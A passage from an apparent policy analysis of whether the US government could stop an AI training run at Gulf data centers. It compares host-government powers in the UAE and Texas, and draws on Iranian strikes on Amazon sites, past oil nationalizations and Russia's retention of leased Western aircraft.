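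A customer that expects a cutoff can lose even less. In August 2025 The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft disabled some of the unit's services in September, but the newspaper reported that the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's Dutch data center and planned to use Amazon instead. Amazon is also American, so Washington would still have had a company it could pressure. A Gulf government that expected a dispute with Washington would probably choose a non-American provider.

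E-mail and stored files are easier to move than a frontier training run, which needs tens of thousands of chips and software written for them. These cases therefore understate how much a cut-off would hurt an AI developer. They are better evidence about motives, because they show that a short interruption can lead governments to pay for alternatives they had considered unnecessary.

### The promise that buyers want

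A buyer choosing an American package wants to know that nobody will switch it off, and leverage requires that somebody can. Suppose *A* is the advantage of the American package over the best alternative, *L* is what the buyer would lose if the service stopped after it had come to rely on it, and *q* is the buyer's estimate of the chance that this will happen. The buyer will choose the American package if

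*A* > *q* × *L*

If a buyer's loss from a cut-off, *L*, would be ten times the American package's advantage over its rival, the buyer will accept the package only if it puts the risk of a cut-off, *q*, below 10%. Washington wants *L* to be large because that gives it leverage. But the larger *L* is, the surer buyers must be that Washington won't cut them off, and each cut-off raises *q* for every other customer.

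For AI chips, *A* is still large because China cannot supply a good substitute in quantity, so Gulf buyers will tolerate considerable risk. *A* is much smaller for e-mail, office software and many AI models. Leverage from dependence is therefore strongest where buyers have the fewest alternatives. At present that is hardware, which is also the layer that keeps working when its supplier stops cooperating.

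In April 2025, shortly before the report about Khan's e-mail, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised that the company would fight in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. Microsoft would also keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland, which European partners could use if it lost. If G42 or the Emirati government obtained the same terms, Microsoft could challenge an order from Washington in court, and a local team could run the service from the backup if the challenge failed.

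The two aims are partly compatible. Washington could promise uninterrupted service unless a customer did something specific, such as seizing an American company's machines or copying its weights. An honest buyer would then put *q* close to zero, while a government planning a seizure would expect to lose everything. Customers would know the terms, though Nvidia's objection that attackers could exploit a kill switch would remain.

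The record so far would make buyers doubt such a promise. Microsoft cut off Nayara because of European sanctions linked to Nayara's Russian shareholder, and Khan lost his account because of a legal case about Israel. Anthropic's customers around the world lost access to two models in June 2026 because the Commerce Department restricted them over concerns about the models themselves. None of these customers had broken an agreement with the supplier. While that restriction was in force, the department was accepting applications from companies that wanted its help selling American models abroad.

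### Trump's threat to tax data centers abroad

On 20 November 2026, four days after the Commerce Department published its list of consortia, Trump appeared to reject part of the policy by threatening a "tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers abroad. At the same press conference, he spoke of blocking such projects outright, saying, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries" (Bragg 2026, *Trump floats taxing U.S. companies constructing data centers overseas*).

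Besides China, Trump had American voters in mind. In that month's midterm elections, voters had favoured limiting data centers in 52 of 53 ballot measures, according to Bragg. Trump urged Americans to welcome the buildings and make the companies pay their communities. Democrats had won control of Congress, which would have to pass any tax (ABC News, *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers*, 2026).

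Congress could do this by widening the advantage that tax law already gives to building at home. Since 2025 companies have been able to deduct the full cost of new servers in the first year, unless they use the servers mainly abroad. However, many of the new members campaigned against data centers and may not want more of them in their own districts.

A ban would be easier for Trump to impose than a tax. He could use the emergency powers act to block the dealings with foreigners that most construction projects abroad involve. More simply, BIS could take American companies off the list of licence-free buyers in the UAE and then refuse their licence applications. Neither step would need a vote in Congress, but companies could challenge a ban in court. Trump has not said he intends to use either power.

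A tax on American builders might weaken US control over Gulf clusters by discouraging American-owned and American-run data centers, where Washington's orders work best. Humain could still buy Nvidia's chips and build its own data centers. It is unclear whether the tax would apply to Stargate UAE, an Emirati-built cluster with American operators. If American companies became only tenants, or left, more of the region's compute would belong to companies that Washington cannot command.

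Ina Fried of Axios points out that American companies also need data centers in several countries for reliability, fast responses and compliance with laws that keep data within a region. Exempting data centers that only serve customers would meet most of these needs while still discouraging frontier training abroad, but Trump did not mention one.

Three days after the threat, the Commerce Department approved the chip sales to Qatar, most of them for American-operated sites. A Gulf government could not tell from the two announcements whether Washington wanted American companies in the region. The more it doubts that those companies will stay, the more reason it has to train its own operators and keep its own copies of the software.

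## What a host government can do because the site is on its territory

A Gulf government can turn a data center off without trained operators or saved software. When Iranian drones set fire to an Amazon site in the UAE in March 2026, the fire services shut off the power while they fought the blaze, according to Tech Newsday's *Drone strikes hit AWS data centres in UAE*. it-daily's *Amazon Web Services under fire* adds that Amazon's staff could return only after coordinating with the local authorities and passing a safety inspection. Nobody had a reason to object during a fire, but for a time Amazon could neither enter its own data center nor switch it on without Emirati permission.

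Officials in Abu Dhabi could do the same even without a fire. They could also use many of the same powers to keep a run going against US wishes.

### Electricity and cooling

State-backed utilities supply Abu Dhabi's data centers, so a government order to a control room could disconnect one within minutes. The machines might keep running for a while on batteries and then on diesel generators. Marks, in *What the Iran War Means for Gulf AI Ambitions*, estimates that backup generators would keep a site running for hours, and that the planned 5 GW campus could not run on diesel at all. The amount of fuel needed supports his estimate. A diesel generator burns roughly 0.27 litres per kilowatt-hour, so a 200 MW site, the size of Stargate UAE's first stage, would need about 54,000 litres an hour, which is more than a full road tanker carries. Police could stop the tankers at the gate, or an official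 could go in and switch off the cooling pumps.

The utility would probably want some warning before a shutdown. In July 2024 a power line fault in northern Virginia made about 60 data centers, drawing about 1,500 MW, switch to backup power almost simultaneously. Grid operators had to cut generation quickly to keep the system stable. The UAE has a much smaller grid, so its engineers would probably disconnect a 1 GW cluster in steps.

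A host government can keep a site's power on as easily as it can cut it off. Washington cannot order an Emirati utility to disconnect a customer, and a host government that wanted a training run to finish could give the cluster priority for electricity over other users.

### Network lines and data

The UAE's telecommunications regulator has wide powers over the lines that leave a data center. Under *Federal Decree-Law No. (3) of 2003 Regulating Telecommunications*, its board can issue instructions on national security grounds with the Cabinet's approval, and can suspend or cancel a network operator's licence. Nobody may connect telecommunications equipment to a network without the regulator's permission. Anyone who refuses to let inspectors in faces a fine of up to 1 million dirhams, about $270,000. The decree-law mostly concerns companies that sell communications, so it is less clear how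 far it applies to a data center's internal network.

The UAE has threatened to use this power against a foreign technology company before. In August 2010 its regulator announced that it would suspend BlackBerry's e-mail, messaging and web services that October because the company sent encrypted data to servers abroad. Three days before the deadline, the regulator said the services now met its rules. Neither side explained publicly what BlackBerry's maker had changed. If the UAE cut the connection of an AI company that was only training a model in Abu Dhabi, the company might hold out longer than BlackBerry's maker, whose customers needed the service every day, but it would lose remote control of the machines in the meantime.

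Officials could also order the local operator to hand over stored files and activity logs, but they could read any that were encrypted only if someone in the country had the keys. CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil* reports that the UAE and Saudi Arabia have both proposed data embassies, under which the host government would give up part of this power.

Local law can also keep data in the country. After the March strikes, some of Amazon's customers, such as government agencies and banks, could not legally move their data to a working site abroad, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, so they had to put up with the outage.

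### The building and the people in it

Emirati courts and prosecutors can already have premises searched and stop people leaving the country, and they often impose travel bans over nothing more than unpaid debts. Martial law would give the government much more. Under the UAE government's *Federal Law No. (11) of 2009 Concerning Martial Laws* (2009), the president can declare it with the approval of the Cabinet and the Supreme Council, which consists of the rulers of the seven emirates. The permitted grounds include war and disasters, but also turmoil abroad that would have a massive effect on the country's security or economy. A declaration lasts up to six months and the government can renew it. While it is in force, the authorities may:

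- search any place at any hour without following the ordinary procedures;
- temporarily seize any company, building or movable item, with compensation for the owner;
- expel foreigners whom they believe to be a threat to security, or detain them;
- restrict travel and censor internet communications;
- order people to do particular work, or forbid them to do it, for appropriate pay.

With the last of these powers, the government could tell a local operator's technicians to keep a cluster running or to shut it down. Private companies must carry out the authorities' orders. The maximum penalty for refusing is two years in prison and a fine of 100,000 dirhams, about $27,000. An American engineer who received conflicting orders from BIS and an Emirati officer would face a much longer sentence at home for disobeying BIS, but the officer could arrest her on the spot. The martial court could then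 hold her for up to 90 days and extend the detention once.

Few other Emirati laws let officials compel people to work. *Federal Decree-Law No. (35) of 2024* allowed the emergency authority to keep people with special skills at their posts in a disaster, but *Federal Decree by Law No. (8) of 2025*, which replaced it in January 2026, has no such clause. The new law does bar licensing bodies from approving any building without a civil defence safety certificate, so the government could delay a new data hall without giving a political reason.

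A 2009 mobilisation law is harsher, but it was meant for armed conflict. Habboush's *If the UAE came under attack* reports that the state could confiscate property and factories for "fair compensation", and could put citizens of countries named by its security council under house arrest and freeze their assets.

Declaring martial law over one data center would alarm foreign companies in the UAE. The government would have little need to do so at a G42 site, because the UAE's national security adviser chairs G42 and could instruct the company directly. Emergency powers matter more at sites that American companies own and run.

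Saudi Arabia has shown how much a Gulf government can obtain by detaining people. In November 2017 the authorities confined scores of princes, ministers and businessmen to the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh, accusing them of corruption. Many were released after signing over property, and the attorney general valued the settlements at more than $100 billion. Most of these men were Saudis with their fortunes in the kingdom. A foreign engineer would have less to hand over, and her embassy would ask about her, but she could give up an administrator's password more easily than those men could give up a company.

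### The same run in Texas and in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI's first Stargate site is in Abilene, Texas. If the run that alarmed the president were there instead of in Abu Dhabi, the federal government could take most of the steps itself.

| Step | Cluster in Texas | Cluster in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| Court order to stop | A federal judge can bind the tenant, the operator and the owner | The judge can bind the American companies. An Emirati owner can ignore the order unless it has something to lose in the United States |
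| Officers at the door | US marshals can force their way in to enforce the order | Washington must ask the Emirati police |
| Disconnection from the grid | A judge can order it, and marshals can see that it happens | Washington must ask, and the state's utilities can do it in minutes |
| Closing network lines | The president can close them if he proclaims a war or a threat of war | Washington must ask, though it can give orders to American carriers at their end of a cable |
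| Inspection | Agents with a warrant can search the same day | BIS's officer in the UAE needs Emirati cooperation |
| Staff who refuse | Marshals can arrest them | Washington can prosecute them if they come within reach |

A US federal judge can issue a temporary restraining order within hours, without first hearing from the company, if waiting would cause irreparable harm. An Emirati court has no duty to enforce such an order. The difference in speed is clearest for inspections. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a foreign government blocks an inspection for 60 days, BIS moves to put the company on a list of businesses whose reliability it could not verify. After another 60 days, it can start moving the company to the Entity List. A host could therefore block an inspection for about four months before BIS began to impose the heavier penalty, and a training run might well finish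 in that time.

The president's legal authority over a site in Texas is less certain than his power to enforce an order there. The emergency powers act covers dealings in which a foreigner has an interest, so it applies much more clearly to a building rented from G42 than to an American company using American machines in the United States. Texas also runs its own electricity grid, largely outside federal regulation, and no statute plainly lets a president disconnect a customer from it. In April 1952 President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and in June the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so.

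When the US government seized the steel mills in 1952, it held them for most of the eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled against it. A president who sent marshals to the data center in Abilene, Texas, might also lose in court later, but the training run would already have stopped. The Emirati government can likewise act first in Abu Dhabi and argue its case afterwards.

### Cooperative, passive and opposed hosts

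If the host cooperated, the US government would be better able to halt a run there than in the United States. One call from the White House to the Emirati president could lead to a power cut within minutes. Nobody would need the American company's consent, and a local court would be unlikely to intervene. The host could also stop clusters that Washington cannot command, such as one where G42 was training its own model. Washington would owe the host a favour, however, and the host could turn the power back on if it changed its mind.

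A passive host would neither help nor interfere. The outcome would then depend on the American tenant and operator, whose engineers could cancel the job from California because nobody had cut the network connection. G42's managers would be free to use the idle machines as they liked. During a crisis, it is hard to tell a passive government from an opposed one. Officials who ask for the request in writing and refer it to a committee may sincerely be cautious, but if the run is nearly finished, a delay of a few days has the same effect as a refusal.

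A host government that opposed cancelling the run would use the powers described above to keep it going or to keep the machines. It could cut the site's outside connection before the cancellation arrived, post police at the doors and order the technicians to stay.

| What Washington wants | Cooperative host | Passive host | Opposed host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop an American tenant's run | It stops even if the company refuses | It stops if the company obeys | It stops only if the company acts first, or if the host lacks the keys and skills to continue |
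| Stop a host-owned company's run | It stops | It continues unless that company agrees | It continues |
| Deny use of a trained model | Police can search for copies and guard the site | This depends on who has the keys | The host may already have a readable copy |
| Prevent growth | The host can pause construction | Export controls work slowly | Export controls work slowly, and the host looks for other suppliers |

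Supporters and critics of the Gulf deals would predict much the same result for a run by an American tenant if the host government cooperated with Washington. They would mostly agree about a passive host too, as long as the tenant obeyed. The claim that location is secondary is tested only when the host is opposed. David Sacks is predicting cooperation when he says that the Gulf states will honour their agreements. He may well be right, but his prediction does not show what Washington could do if he were wrong.

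### What a seized cluster is worth

How far a host would go depends partly on what it would gain. At a G42 site, a state-backed company already owns the building and the chips, so a seizure would gain the state only the American tenant's work, and the tenant would stop paying rent. If Blackwell chips rented for $3 an hour, 35,000 of them would bring in about $2.5 million a day. Seizing an American-owned site in Qatar or an Amazon data center would give the host new hardware, but a large company would claim compensation.

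Continuing the American training run would benefit the host most and be the hardest to achieve. The host would need the training code, the latest checkpoint in readable form and people who understood both. If the machines had to fetch keys from the United States, the run would probably end at its first restart. If copies of the keys were on site, the host could continue until its engineers met a problem they could not solve.

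Starting its own training run would take the host government longer but depend less on the Americans. With physical access, technicians can wipe the servers and reset their passwords. The operating system and the main training programs are free to download, and Nvidia's existing drivers would keep working. Setting up and testing a large cluster this way might take several weeks, or longer if the network equipment had to be configured from scratch.

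The seized machines would be powerful enough to train a large model. Meta reported in the model card released with the weights that training the largest Llama 3 model took 30.84 million hours of H100 time, or about 1.3 million chip-days. If a Blackwell chip does twice the work of an H100, 35,000 Blackwells could repeat that run in about 18 days. But Llama 3 was a leading model in 2024, and to match today's best, the host would need researchers as well as chips. Just Security's contributors judge that G42 has less talent and capacity than the big American cloud companies. Most of the software that G42's customers use is also American, as EnterpriseAM points out, so a seized site would lose much of its commercial business.

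A host government can deny the Americans use of the cluster without any technical skill, by locking the gate. The tenant would lose computing capacity and any work that existed only at the site. This would hurt a company that did half its training in the Gulf much more than one that did a tenth of it there. A developer with a recent checkpoint at home could resume training on other machines, if it could find enough of them. In a short dispute, the host could bargain over access to the cluster but could make little use of it. Over months, the cluster would become more useful to the host as the host's engineers learned to run it, though the cluster's chips would fall behind newer ones.

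### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

A host can lose control of its data centers as well. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American bases. Brookings dates the first damage to Amazon's sites to 1 March. According to The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026), Amazon said two of its facilities in the UAE "were directly struck" and a drone landing near a third, in Bahrain, damaged equipment there. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that the company expected a long recovery. Some of the damage came from the water used to put out the fires.

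Amazon designs its services to survive the loss of a building. According to Fortune (2026), it divides each region into at least three zones, separated by what it calls a meaningful distance, so that a fire or flood in one leaves the others working. The design can cope with losing one zone, but the attack took two of the UAE's three offline. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reports that by the end of April, 37 of Amazon's services in the country were still listed as disrupted and the company had suspended billing there.

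In Bahrain, drone activity disrupted a second zone in April, and the whole AWS region went offline. Missiles hit Amazon's sites there again in July, after a ceasefire collapsed. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* reports that Iranian state media claimed to have destroyed the data center. That was an exaggeration, or at least Amazon has not repeated the claim. Iran's Revolutionary Guards had justified the original strike by saying the site helped provide intelligence to the American military.

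On 15 September Amazon said that it could not restore customer data and resources kept only in Bahrain, or only in one of the three UAE zones. It explained that the damage in Bahrain went beyond what its backup systems could withstand (Help Net Security, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Work on the other two UAE zones continued. After the March attack, Amazon had advised customers in Bahrain to move, and most did so before the April disruption, according to The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*.

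Military force can therefore stop a training run and destroy the compute for the next one, but it does not destroy copies kept elsewhere. A developer that kept its only checkpoint in Abu Dhabi could lose months of work to one drone, but with a backup in Virginia it would lose machines and time. Neither the US nor the UAE government controlled which of Amazon's buildings were lost.

Iran's Revolutionary Guards have also released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the site in the president's case, Just Security reports, though satellite images suggested that construction was going ahead. In September, more than a year after the announcement, OpenAI had not signed a lease for its expected fifth of the 5 GW campus, Tom's Hardware reported, citing The Wall Street Journal. Just Security's contributors estimated that a data center in the UAE would probably earn less than one in the United States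 if the war delayed the project by six months, raised construction costs by a tenth and added yearly war insurance at 0.5% of the investment.

Experts disagree about how well the Gulf states can protect such sites. Marks argues that a data center is no more vulnerable to missiles than an oil refinery or a desalination plant, which the Gulf states already defend, and that the question is whether governments will extend the same air defences to data centers. The Brookings researchers doubt that reinforced walls, underground halls, anti-drone jamming and air defence, which are available but costly, would reliably stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones or protect the power supply outside the fence.

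The UAE is considering underground and blast-resistant buildings and spreading the project over several sites. Both changes would also affect an attempt to halt a run. With several sites, a cooperative government would have to shut down more buildings, and an American company would have to send commands to more places, although a single run is hard to spread across distant sites.

The United States could destroy a cluster that an opposed host refused to shut down. Iran's attacks suggest that this would not be technically difficult if the cluster were in an ordinary building, though a strike on a bunker would be less certain to succeed. Either strike would mean bombing a partner that hosts American troops, and would probably kill some of the technicians, who might include Americans.

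## What oil nationalizations show about takeovers of foreign-run assets

In September 1951 the British cabinet considered sending troops to keep a British company in control of the oil refinery at Abadan in Iran, then the largest in the world. Iran's parliament had voted that spring to take it over. The cabinet decided against force, partly because President Truman would not support it. Britain instead withdrew staff, blocked oil sales and went to court. Washington could use similar measures against a government that seized an AI cluster.

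Governments took over many more foreign-run oil businesses in the 1970s, including most of those in the Gulf. The theory economists usually use to predict when a host government will act against an investor dates from the same period.

### The obsolescing bargain

The economist Raymond Vernon set out the theory of the obsolescing bargain in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971). Before an oil company invests, it is in the stronger position because it has money and skills that the host country lacks and could take them elsewhere, so the host offers good terms. Once the company has drilled wells and laid pipelines, it cannot take them away. *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model* (Eden, Lenway and Schuler, 2004), which summarizes the theory, calls these assets "hostages". Meanwhile the government sees large profits leaving the country, and its own people learn the business. It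 asks for higher taxes, then for shares, and may finally take everything.

A simplified formula shows when a seizure pays. Suppose an asset earns a profit *R* each year when the foreign company runs it. The contract gives the government a share *s*, and the government could earn a share *e* of the same profit if it ran the asset itself. If the yearly cost of sanctions, lawsuits and lost investment is *C*, the government gains from a seizure when

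(*e* − *s*) × *R* > *C*

If an oil field makes a profit of $100 million a year under a contract that gives the government half, and a state company could make $70 million from it, seizing the field gains the government $20 million a year before penalties. If the oil price then rises enough to double the profit, the gain rises to $40 million a year, but the penalties may be no higher.

The evidence on oil fits this reasoning. *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, by Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin, covers oil nationalizations around the world from 1960 to 2006 and finds that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. The study measured institutions by the limits on rulers and the level of democracy, according to VoxEU's *High oil prices and the return of resource nationalism*, and the result also held within individual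 countries over time. The Gulf monarchies score low on both measures.

The theory's predictions are much less accurate outside mining and oil. Kobrin (1987), in *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries*, examined 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 developing countries. Bargaining power explained the terms companies got, but he did not find that it tended to shift to the host country over time. In Mexico's car industry, the government was strongest at the start, when foreign carmakers wanted to enter the market, and it lost bargaining power as they built ties with local suppliers and dealers. Eden and colleagues explain that manufacturers can keep a host dependent by continually supplying new technology that local firms can't easily copy.

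An AI cluster has some features of both oil and manufacturing. Like a refinery, its halls and substations cannot be moved, but the host depends on the supplier for newer chips, much as it would depend on a foreign manufacturer for new technology. In Vernon's terms, David Sacks is predicting that the Gulf bargain will not obsolesce.

Investors can also raise *C* by giving other countries a reason to object. In the 1960s the American copper company Kennecott tied its Chilean mine to customers and lenders in Europe and Japan. When Chile nationalized the mines in 1971, Kennecott recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while Anaconda, which had no such allies, initially got nothing. Stargate UAE already has a Japanese partner, SoftBank, so a seizure there would give both Japan and the US a reason to object.

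### Iran, 1951 to 1954

The Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which later became BP, belonged mostly to the British government. After Iran voted to nationalize it, Iranian officials asked tanker captains to sign receipts saying their cargo was Iran's property. The company told the captains to refuse, and the tankers left empty. The refinery had nowhere to put its products and shut down at the end of July.

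Britain imposed sanctions in August. It stopped sending Iran sugar and steel, blocked Iran's access to its money in British banks and withdrew staff from the oil fields. The last British employees left Abadan in early October. Iran had expected to hire other foreign technicians, but only Italy agreed to provide them. The United States, West Germany, Sweden, Belgium, the Netherlands and Pakistan refused.

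Despite the loss of staff, Iranian engineers restarted part of the refinery and supplied the country's own needs. But Iran could not replace its export trade, because the few large companies that controlled most of the world's tankers and foreign refineries boycotted Iranian oil and pumped more elsewhere. Kuwait more than doubled its output between 1950 and 1952, while Iran's fell by about 96%.

The company also went to court over individual cargoes. In July 1952 the Royal Navy forced the Italian tanker *Rose Mary* into Aden, a British possession, where a court ruled the next year that the oil on board belonged to Anglo-Iranian. Courts in Venice and Tokyo let other buyers keep their oil, but by then most shipowners had decided the risk was too great. Britain had also taken Iran to the International Court of Justice, which ruled by nine votes to five in July 1952 that it had no jurisdiction.

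In August 1953 the American and British intelligence services organised the coup that overthrew Iran's prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddegh. In 1954 a consortium of Western companies, in which Anglo-Iranian held 40%, took over running the fields and shared the profits equally with Iran. The Iranian state still kept legal ownership of the oil and the refinery.

Britain's economic pressure therefore took effect within months, but Iran's government held out for more than two years. In the formula's terms, *e* had fallen to about 4%, so the seizure was costing Iran far more than it gained, and Mosaddegh carried on for political reasons that the formula leaves out. Iran also kept making petrol for its own drivers without British staff or foreign buyers. A host that wanted a seized model only for its own security services would be in the same position.

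### Libya and Iraq

Twenty years later BP tried some of the same methods in Libya and failed. On 7 December 1971 Libya took over BP's half of the Sarir oil field, in protest at Britain's failure to stop Iran from occupying three islands in the Gulf. BP withdrew its staff and warned that it would claim any cargo from the field. Italian courts rejected its claims, and the Soviet Union and its allies bought some of the oil.

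In June 1973 Libya took the other half of Sarir from Nelson Bunker Hunt, a Texan oilman. On 1 September it claimed 51% of the other large companies' operations, and the following February it took everything belonging to three that had resisted, including Texaco.

In January 1971 the companies had secretly agreed to supply replacement oil to any of them that lost production for standing up to Libya. This helped Hunt to hold out but did not get his field back. The US State Department protested and discouraged American firms from buying the disputed oil, but Washington imposed no embargo. Hunt sued an American company that had bought some, and in 1979 the Supreme Court of Texas, his home state, ruled against him.

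International arbitrators were more sympathetic to the oil companies. One ruled in October 1973 that Libya had broken its contract with BP, and another ordered Libya in 1977 to give Texaco and its partner their concessions back. Libya never returned them. It settled with BP for about £17 million in cash and with Texaco and its partner for $152 million worth of crude oil.

Iraq's dispute took less time. The Iraq Petroleum Company, which belonged to British, Dutch, French and American oil companies and an Armenian family's firm, cut production at its main field, Kirkuk, by almost half in the spring of 1972. The company gave commercial reasons, but the government saw the cut as pressure and nationalized the field on 1 June. The company threatened to sue buyers, but Iraq split the owners by letting the French shareholder keep buying its usual share on the old terms. Neither Britain nor the United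 States had diplomatic relations with Baghdad at the time. The company settled nine months later, paying old claims for royalties and receiving 15 million tonnes of oil.

Many more independent refiners and state-owned oil companies were looking for supplies than in 1951, and the Soviet Union was now willing to buy oil and had helped Iraq develop a large field of its own. Libyan and Iraqi employees could now do much of the work. Above all, the world had little spare production capacity by 1973, so buyers who avoided disputed oil had trouble replacing it.

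### Saudi Arabia and Abu Dhabi

The Saudi government bought Aramco, which ran the kingdom's oil fields, in stages from its four American owners. Under a 1972 agreement, it acquired 25% of the business at the start of 1973. It raised its share to 60% in 1974 and completed the purchase in 1980, with terms backdated to 1976. The owners argued over the price and the pace but had little hope of stopping the takeover, since they expected a worse outcome if they refused.

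Aramco kept its organisation and thousands of American employees. The four former owners continued to provide technical services for about 21 cents a barrel and marketed most of the oil. But long before the purchase was complete, the company was following Saudi government orders against American wishes, as when it carried out the 1973 oil embargo.

| Country | Output before the takeover, barrels a day | Output afterwards | Who ran the fields afterwards |
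|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 664,000 in 1950 | 27,000 in 1952; 720,000 in 1957 | Iranians, then a Western consortium from 1954 |
| Libya | 2.8 million in 1971 | 2.2 million in 1973; 1.5 million in 1975 | State companies at fields taken whole; foreign companies at most others |
| Iraq | 1.7 million in 1971 | 1.5 million in 1972; 2.0 million in 1973 | A state company at Kirkuk; foreign companies in the south until 1975 |
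| Saudi Arabia | 6.0 million in 1972 | 8.5 million in 1974; 9.9 million in 1980 | Aramco, with most of its foreign staff |

Libya's falling output is a poor measure of how well the companies' resistance worked. The government ordered some of the cuts, and demand fell after prices jumped in 1973 and 1974. Libya's oil revenue roughly tripled between 1971 and 1974, even though it sold much less oil.

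Abu Dhabi, the host in the president's case, was more cautious than any of the four. It took 60% of its main onshore concession in 1974 and left the other 40% with its Western partners for another 40 years. When that agreement expired, it brought foreign companies back as minority partners, this time including a Chinese state company. This record suggests that the Emirati government prefers to own the controlling share and keep foreign companies operating there. G42's position as landlord to American tenants already resembles that arrangement.

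AI clusters may be most likely to follow the Saudi pattern, and the boycotts of Iran and Libya are no guide to that outcome. A host that gradually buys the chips, the operator and the staff's services never carries out the open seizure that would provoke a response. In an emergency, the American engineers still working there would be employees or contractors of a company that takes instructions from the host.

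### Western aircraft stranded in Russia

Airliners, like AI clusters, depend on parts and software from a few foreign manufacturers, while oil wells can run on equipment from many countries. In 2022, Russia kept leased airliners after their foreign owners asked for them back. According to Estado de Minas' *O que impede a devolução de mais de 200 aviões arrendados* (2026), Russian airlines had 515 aircraft on foreign leases in February 2022, worth about $10 billion, and 407 stayed in the country.

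The foreign owners of aircraft leased to Russian airlines had roughly two weeks to get them out of Russia in 2022. *Russian Aircraft Lessor Policy Claims* (Butcher 2025), a judgment of the High Court in London on the owners' insurance, gives the chronology. On 24 February, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, BIS tightened its controls on aircraft and parts. The EU gave leasing companies until 28 March to end their contracts. AerCap, the largest of them, asked 16 Russian airlines on 26 February to fly its aircraft to France, Spain or Ireland. The next day Russia's prosecutor general warned that helping a foreign organisation against the country's security could be treason, punishable by up to 20 years in prison.

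Airlines flew a few aircraft to Turkey, Egypt and Mexico in the first days of March, and the owners recovered them there. AerCap also tried to ground two jets in the Dominican Republic, but both returned to Russia. The Russian aviation authority then advised airlines to stop flying foreign-registered jets abroad, from 6 March for departures and 8 March for return flights. The government banned aircraft exports from 10 March.

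The owners' side still had a legal means of grounding the fleet, because many of the jets were on Bermuda's register. On 12 March Bermuda suspended the certificates of airworthiness they needed to fly. Two days later President Vladimir Putin signed a law that let Russia issue its own certificates. The transport minister told senators on 22 March that Russia had moved almost 800 aircraft to its own register, a total that presumably included jets leased from Russian or other non-Western firms. He said foreign companies would not service the aircraft because "we took someone else's property".

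Bermuda's certificates resembled the expiring permission that some researchers want to build into AI chips. But an aircraft can physically fly without a valid certificate, so Russia needed only a new law to replace Bermuda's. A new law would not help a host country whose chips stopped working without a signature from the United States.

Russian airlines kept receiving spare parts through third countries. A Reuters analysis of customs records found that at least $1.2 billion of parts reached them between May 2022 and June 2023, according to Cyprus Mail's *How Russia keeps its fleet of Western jets in the air* (2023). A Ural Airlines Airbus grounded in November 2022 received an American-made navigation part three days later and was back in service within another week or so.

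Despite sanctions, Russian airlines got Western aircraft parts from suppliers in China, Turkey, Central Asia, Moldova and the UAE, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Airlines Import $1.2Bln Worth of Western Parts Despite Sanctions* (2023). The Finnish broadcaster Yle later counted about 4,000 shipments up to September 2024, about a third of them from the UAE, according to Air Data News' *Russia reportedly received €1 billion in spare parts for Boeing and Airbus*. Some Emirati traders therefore already have experience supplying parts for machines under a Western embargo, though for another country's airlines.

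Four years on, the fleet is clearly in decline. In June 2026 the newspaper Kommersant found that the 11 largest Russian airlines were not using 130 of their 673 aircraft, or 19%, when about 10% would be normal in summer (figures via the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN). The excess averages about two percentage points a year, less than the 5% of its chips that a cluster might lose to failure each year. Russian airlines can also buy fuel and tyres almost anywhere.

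The newest aircraft have been affected most. S7, Russia's largest private airline, had 32 of its Airbus A320neo jets on the ground because it could not get their engines serviced, and Ural Airlines was using none of its eight A321neos. Older models have more parts in circulation and more mechanics who know them. If AI clusters follow the same pattern, the latest racks would be harder for a host to maintain than older servers.

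Russia has also accepted more dangerous flying. Its aviation regulator grounded more than 480 aircraft, about half the passenger fleet, for safety violations between 2023 and 2025 and documented cases of faked maintenance, according to Verkkouutiset's *Viranomaiset myöntävät*. In October 2026 the government asked Vietnam to lease it aircraft with crews and maintenance included, after Ethiopia had refused (Tescan 2026, *Rusia a cerut unei mici țări asiatice să-i închirieze avioane*).

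The owners were paid more often than they got their aircraft back. By the end of 2025 Russian airlines had settled claims over 204 jets, 145 of them in 2023, according to Vedomosti's *Авиакомпании в 2025 году завершили страховое урегулирование по 50 самолетам* (2026). The state paid for many of the early deals, spending about 300 billion roubles, mostly from its National Wealth Fund, before the money ran out in early 2024, the Russian magazine Expert reported. For the other aircraft, airlines pay rent in roubles into special Russian bank accounts that sanctions bar the owners from using, according to The Insider, a Russian news site.

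Other owners turned to their insurers. In June 2025 Mr Justice Butcher ruled that war-risk policies covered the loss of aircraft in Russia. The case concerned 147 aircraft and 16 engines insured for $4.7 billion, and AerCap was entitled to about $1 billion (Law Society of Ireland, *AerCap's $1 billion award in insurance case*, 2025). AerCap first claimed $3.4 billion, but settlements and recoveries reduced the claim to about $2 billion, and its policy capped war-risk payments at $1.2 billion (Insurance Business, *Lloyd's, AIG, Chubb, Swiss Re hit by Russian jet decision*).

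Getting the award took more than three years, and AerCap spent £81 million on lawyers. The insurers won permission to appeal in March 2026, according to ch-aviation's *Insurers win appeal right in $1bn Russia jet case*. They dispute the date of the loss, among other points. The judge put it at 10 March 2022, when the export ban took effect (Oddy (2026), *Russian Aircraft Policy Claims*). If he was right, the owners lost their aircraft 14 days after the invasion. No later lawsuit or shortage of parts has forced Russia to return the fleet, and its transport ministry now plans to extend the rules that let airlines keep the remaining jets, so that they last until the end of 2028.

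### How far a cluster resembles an oil field

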